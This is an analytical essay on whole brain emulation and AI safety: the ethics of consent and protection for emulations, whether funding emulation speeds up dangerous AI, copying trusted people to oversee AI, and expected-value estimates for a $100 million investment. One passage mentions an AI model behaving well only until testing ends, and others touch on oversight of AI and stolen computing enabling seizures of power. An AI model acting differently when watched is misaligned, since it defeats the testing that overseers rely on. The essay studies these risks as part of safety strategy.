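The first human emulations could be faulty. A volunteer in a medical trial can normally withdraw, but someone who has had a destructive scan has no biological life to return to. Consent before the scan therefore has to cover what the engineers should do if the emulation wakes up confused or in pain, including when they should pause it and who may decide to try again.

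Bostrom and Shulman hold that if a mind can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. They add that consent is not always enough, because one unusually compliant person could agree to be copied, and the copies could form an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all consented. A minimum wage or guaranteed free time for each copy would protect them better, but employers could avoid such a law by moving the files to another country.

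Enforcing any of these rules would require inspections, since an owner could secretly imprison or torture an emulation on a private computer. Bostrom and Shulman propose digital inspectors that would report only whether a crime was taking place and then forget the visit. All parties could read an inspector's source code to check that it did nothing else. But owners might use encryption to hide emulations, and a government with access to every computer could also use that access to find its critics.

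Theft may be the hardest crime to prevent, because one leak is enough and nobody can recall the copies. If a host has a 1% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one over a century is about 63%. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that publishing emulation technology openly makes it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if serious security flaws are unavoidable. They tentatively favour open research and open-source software. People's scans would have to stay private either way, and publishing the software would make a stolen scan easier to run.

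Chomanski (2022) argues that the vulnerability of emulations depends more on institutional design than on individual ethics. This seems right, because a kind owner can sell the company or lose the password. But institutions also depend on who has power when they are set up. Emulations will need protection most at the beginning, when they are few and may have no votes. Biological people will need it later, when emulations may outnumber them. That majority would then control the laws protecting biological people, despite having had no part in writing them.

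## Whether to speed up or hold back emulation research

Emulation research is so small that one rich donor could transform it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates spending on it at the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so a billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times the field's annual budget. Some people would welcome such a gift because they think emulations could help make AI safe, but others think the research would help AI companies build dangerous AI sooner.

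### Why emulations might be safer than AI

If testers find no dangerous behaviour in an AI model, the model may be safe, or it may be behaving well only until the tests are over. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) discusses emulation among the designs that might give people better reasons for trust than a passed test. It found only two papers in that category from the companies it covered.

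An emulation would be a familiar kind of mind. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) summarises Bostrom's reasons for thinking this would help. People have long experience of predicting one another, an emulation could also predict people, and it should start with human motives and values. Bostrom also considered whether emulations would change the world more gradually than AI, leaving more time to respond.

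Nick Bostrom doubted all of this, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*. Nobody would know how an edited emulation would behave, whereas engineers can design AI to be understandable. Human nature may be a poor template, since humans often treat one another badly. A slower change would also give more groups time to build their own emulations, which could make emulations harder to control.

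Bostrom's most serious doubt is that a copy may need to be more accurate to preserve a person's values than to preserve their usefulness. An employer would soon notice if a copied accountant made arithmetic errors, but might take years to notice that she had become more willing to hide mistakes.

Even good emulations would only postpone the problem of AI safety, because somebody would eventually build purpose-built AI too. If r₁ is the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in catastrophe, and r₂ is the chance that the later arrival of AI does, the total risk is

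r₁ + (1 − r₁) × r₂

Suppose that building AI directly carries a 20% risk and emulation carries a 10% risk. Emulating people first then reduces the total risk only if it brings the risk from the later transition to AI below about 11%. It might, because AI would have less of a lead over fast emulated people than over biological ones. Bostrom thought emulation probably made the first transition safer, but he was unsure whether it reduced the total risk.

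### Copying trusted people

According to the memo, the most common proposal is to copy trusted people and run them fast while others build advanced AI. For example, a government might scan a respected judge and have fifty copies of her review what AI systems do. At $40,000 an hour each, the copies would cost $2 million an hour, and together they would occupy 1% of the AI chips in the memo's forecast for the end of 2027. The same $2 million would pay 10,000 biological professionals for an hour, and they could use AI tools to help check the AI.

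Scanning might also produce flawed copies, and the memo warns that one could be "effectively drunk or insane". Even perfect copies would face a situation no judge has faced. The original judge stayed honest for thirty years among colleagues who might have noticed a bribe and under higher courts that could overrule her. Her copies would run in a data centre with power over the most valuable technology in the world, so her record is weak evidence of how they would behave. They would also share her blind spots, and an argument that corrupted one copy would probably corrupt the rest. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* adds that enhanced emulations would make society very unequal, and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well.

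The memo questions whether a copied human would be more trustworthy than an AI, because researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model and will have tested it far more. The argument about visibility seems weak, since engineers could also read every variable in an emulation, though they would have less practice at interpreting them. The argument about testing is better, because AI developers can put a model through millions of trial situations and retrain it whenever it fails. To do the same to an emulation, they would have to repeatedly deceive and rewrite a person.

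A more ambitious plan is to enhance a trustworthy emulation until it is superintelligent. The memo's objection is that even small chemical changes in the brain alter personality, and making someone far cleverer would be a much larger change. Engineers would probably find its effects harder to interpret than the effects of changing an AI whose design they control.

### Studying emulations to learn what people value

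An emulation could be useful without having any power. Researchers could study a few emulations as working examples of human values and apply what they learned to the design of AI. This would take much less computing than running a staff of emulated overseers. But people's values differ, so researchers might have to scan many people, and the scan would kill each person scanned.

Researchers can learn about human values more easily without emulation. The memo points out that language models already represent human morality in detail because they learned from human writing, and that living people can answer surveys and take part in experiments. Neuroscientists may also work out how the brain forms values long before anyone finishes an emulation.

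An emulation could add evidence about what a person would come to believe after decades of reflection, which no survey can measure. But long-term development is also the hardest thing to emulate, speed up and check. To find out what the person would think after fifty years, researchers would have to trust the learning rules they were least able to test.

### How partial emulations could speed up AI

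In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation), Bostrom predicted that attempts at emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before they produced even a crude, distorted emulation. Neuromorphic AI borrows from the brain's design without copying any particular person. Bostrom regards the two technologies as coupled, so funding progress in one also funds progress in the other. Neuromorphic AI could be worse than either emulation or AI that engineers designed from the start, because it might be harder to understand than the engineered AI and lack the compassion of a whole person.

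*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops this into an argument against nearly all research that aims at emulation:

1. An emulation has to reproduce many different aspects of the brain, and some are much harder to reproduce than others.
2. Researchers will therefore be able to emulate the easier ones long before they can emulate a person.
3. If these partial emulations do anything powerful, AI companies will find ways to use them.
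4. The research therefore does harm until it is almost finished, and most projects will stop before then.

For example, one team might emulate a mouse and begin the long job of scaling up to a human. Another could take the mouse's cortex, make it vastly larger, and train it as companies train any other AI. The result might be very capable and have nothing like human values. Another risk, according to the essay, is that a team that can't measure some feature of the brain may train a neural network to fill the gap, which could make the model more capable without making it more human.

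Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not help AI research very much, since copying a brain need not depend on working out its algorithms. But a commenter on the essay thinks copying without understanding is impractical. They say even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time if it has to simulate every transistor. If brains are similar, engineers will need shortcuts, which they can find only by learning how the brain works.

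Another commenter argues that spillover hardly matters, because a government ban on AI research would stop anyone from using the discoveries, and without a ban AI companies would build superintelligence anyway. The essay's author replies that small-scale conceptual research is hard to police, so powerful new ideas from neuroscience could make a ban fail.

The author also sees a contradiction in the plan. If an emulated person could do something decisive that AI can't, the project must have put that ability on a computer before it finished the emulation, and someone else could have taken it. This objection is strong against plans in which emulations outthink AI, but weaker against plans in which people trust emulations more, since being trusted doesn't require any ability that AI lacks.

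The memo tries to measure the harm. It lists 20 major advances in AI and finds that neuroscience strongly influenced only two, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks of 1989. It guesses that neuroscience now accounts for about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Spending that much on emulation would therefore bring AI forward by

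0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days

with a range of 0.2 to 4 days. The calculation treats emulation research as average neuroscience, though a project that looks for the brain's learning rules could easily be several times as useful to AI developers.

More importantly, the essay and the memo estimate different things. The essay is about the possible danger of a project that gets close to a working emulation, and $100 million won't pay for that. The past is also a poor guide to such a project, because neuroscientists have never understood the brain's learning rules well enough for AI companies to copy them. A small programme could be almost harmless even if a large, successful one were dangerous.

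Even people who share the essay's worry disagree about connectomes. One commenter thinks the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns, and that a map of a whole brain would reveal little about this that small laboratories haven't already measured, but much more about the parts of the brain that produce innate drives. Those parts contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and researchers carefully describe about ten a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Knowing which groups make people compassionate could help someone design a compassionate AI, but it would do little to make AI more capable.

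The essay responds that an emulation project would map the cortex too, and that funders have a bad record of telling safe research from dangerous research. Both points are fair reasons to choose projects carefully, but they don't show that all projects are equally risky. A map of the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger and aggression, is much less useful to an AI company than a working theory of how the cortex learns.

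### Stolen computers and seizures of power

Emulation could also be dangerous if it succeeded. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) connect the danger to computer security. A group that wants a million emulated hackers has to buy the hardware to run them, unless computing time is easy to steal and the group can run them on other people's machines. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be more likely to destabilise international politics in that case. For the first few years, the size of an emulation would offer some protection, because nobody could secretly use 20,000 of other people's chips for long. If better methods cut the requirement a thousandfold, an emulation would need only 20 chips and would be easy to hide.

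Eckersley and Sandberg lean against delaying emulation research, despite the risks of stolen computing time, stolen scans and armies of obedient copies. They argue that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because computers would still be slower and its effects would be more gradual. They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

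Their argument about slow computers is much weaker now than it was in 2014. AI companies buy enormous numbers of chips for their own purposes. By the memo's figures, the world's stock of chips could have run about 900 emulations at the end of 2025 and could run 5,000 at the end of 2027. Whenever emulation arrives, AI data centres will probably already have the hardware for a sudden expansion, and hurrying the research by a few years won't change that.

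### Why these plans need AI to slow down

Because human-level AI will probably come first, most of these plans work only if governments then stop AI from advancing much further. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes how this might happen. In the late 2030s, cyberattacks, drone wars and mass unemployment lead to a ban on AI models larger than GPT-7. Smaller models remain in everyday use while researchers turn to emulation. A company that has already emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys prepares to emulate a human, using brain scans collected from volunteers.

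In this story, the company expects to correct the emulation's mental faults by trial and error, and safety rules require the work to take place in a high-security laboratory. These precautions would be sensible with an ordinary AI, but they would mean imprisonment and repeated brain surgery for a person who had just woken up from a brain scan. Bradley and Saad argue that AI developers should avoid both building AI that threatens humanity and mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration. Developers would find it hard to do both with the first human emulation.

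How long a ban would have to last depends on which AI it allowed. If it allowed AI that could run laboratories and design microscopes, emulation might take one to several years. If it stopped AI near today's level, emulation would follow something like Schons's schedule, and the ban would have to last until at least the late 2040s. A ban with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years.

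A ban on large models would also leave a loophole, because an experiment with a partial emulation might need very little computing power. The commenter who defends connectomes expects researchers developing alternatives to language models to present themselves as allies of any campaign for a pause. The commenter thinks most of them would be sincere but would still be making AI more dangerous.

Slowing AI without stopping it would give emulation researchers more time, but probably not enough. If human-level AI is four years away at full speed, it would be eight years away at half speed, and emulation is likely to take much longer than that.

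### What arriving sooner would be worth

Suppose governments do ban further AI development while emulation research continues. Money spent today then makes a difference only if the ban collapses after the date when the emulations are ready and before the date when they would otherwise have been ready. The memo estimates how likely this is. Say that the ban has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, that emulations take T months to build with the extra money, and that they would take Δ months longer without it. The ban has to survive for T months and then collapse within the next Δ months. The chance of this is roughly

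h × Δ × e^(−hT)

If h is very small, the ban would have lasted long enough anyway. If h is large, the ban collapses before the emulations are ready, with or without the money. The expression is largest when h = 1/T, which means that the ban lasts on average as long as the emulations take to build. At that point the chance is

Δ ÷ (e × T)

The memo assumes that $100 million saves 0.3 months and that the work takes 12 months, so the chance is at most 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. The chance is about 0.2% if the ban lasts ten years on average, and less than 0.04% if it lasts two months on average.

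The memo settles on 0.3% and multiplies it by three more guesses. It gives a 10% chance that copies of trusted people could improve safety in a way that nothing cheaper could, and a 10% chance that the world would then manage to agree on a ban. It also assumes that emulations arriving in time would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) by ten percentage points. The total benefit of the $100 million is then

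0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

or three in a million. The memo concludes that the investment is probably not worth making. But if the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, a reduction of three in a million saves 24,000 lives on average, at about $4,200 each. Governments often pay far more than that to prevent a death on the roads. So the memo's conclusion depends on there being better ways to spend the money on AI safety.

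The lost day of AI preparation, which the memo calls negligible, could matter more because the benefit is also tiny. If one more year of preparation would reduce the risk by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days would raise the risk by about 22 in a million, seven times the benefit. With the same benefit and delay, the spending does more harm than good if a year of preparation reduces the risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points.

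All these numbers are guesses, and the 0.3 months is the easiest to dispute. The memo assumes that even if AI is 20 years away and the field spends $3 billion by then, that work will save only three months once AI arrives, because AI could redo most of it quickly. That seems reasonable for software but much less so for experiments that must run at the speed of living animals. If early spending could cut a five-year project to four years, the chance of making a difference could be as high as 12 ÷ (2.718 × 48), or about 9%, ten times the memo's maximum.

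The two 10% guesses matter just as much, since doubling either one doubles the benefit. Nobody has good evidence for them. The chance of the ban collapsing could also change over time, falling as inspectors gained experience or rising as chips became cheaper and easier to hide.

The memo excludes, by design, any value that emulations might have in the long run, including any help they might give humans in keeping a place alongside AI. But counting that value wouldn't necessarily favour speed, since arriving nine days sooner would make almost no difference in the long run. People who will die before emulation arrives have more reason to hurry, and *Superintelligence 27* notes that concern for people alive today favours faster progress in general. But good brain preservation would help those who die before then more than slightly faster research would, because a well-preserved brain can be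 kept until emulation is possible.

### What a funder could pay for

| Option | Use if AI comes first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Emulating small animals | Tests whether a scan can predict behaviour | Any learning rules it finds could help AI developers |
| Scanning mammal brains | Useful only if the scan recorded the right molecules | Very expensive, and AI could soon do it better |
| Preserving human brains | Keeps people's chance of emulation open | They can't choose who runs them later |
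| Making rules in advance | Protects the first emulations | Later governments may ignore the rules |
| Waiting for AI to do the work | Costs almost nothing now | Some experiments can't be hurried later |

Schons wants to make neuroscience more like an industry, since the work is now scattered among academic laboratories. A single project on flies or fish, at roughly the $100 million he estimates for a fly-sized emulation, would show whether function can be inferred from structure before anyone risked billions on mammals. But the memo expects such spending to have almost no useful effect if human-level AI is less than five years away, because hiring people and building laboratories takes years. It also expects sharply diminishing returns, estimating that $10 million saves 0.15 months and $1 billion saves 0.5 months.

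Scanning a whole mouse should probably wait for the results from small animals. According to the memo, a finished mouse connectome would be useful only if it happened to record the right molecules, and nobody can know which those are without a theory of how the neurons work. A funder who accepts the argument about innate drives could pay to map the regions that produce those drives before the cortex.

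Research on preservation reveals very little about how brains learn, so it is unlikely to help AI companies. Its risks fall on the people who are preserved. McKenzie and colleagues mention the danger that a person's mind could be run on a system controlled by someone whose interests differ from theirs, which they say should most worry people who believe the emulation would really be them. Money for preservation would therefore achieve more if some of it funded trusts that could refuse to hand over a brain.

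Regulations would take little effort to write and would be useful whether AI or emulation came first. A government could decide now which animal tests must succeed before anyone scans a person, who may run a scan, and whether a partial emulation counts as AI under a future ban. It would also have to decide what researchers may publish. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour openness, while the essay implies that publishing the brain's learning rules would be reckless. One compromise is to publish security methods and test results but keep new learning rules secret. Secrecy would make the results harder to check, and the learning rules might leak anyway.

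Waiting for AI is the cheapest option, and by the memo's figures it loses little time. It is a bad choice only for work that can't be hurried, such as recording how the same animals change over their whole lives. A funder who expects human-level AI within five years could reasonably pay for these recordings, preservation and rules, and leave the rest to AI. If human-level AI is 20 years away, there is time to try to emulate a fly and find out whether a mouse is worth attempting.
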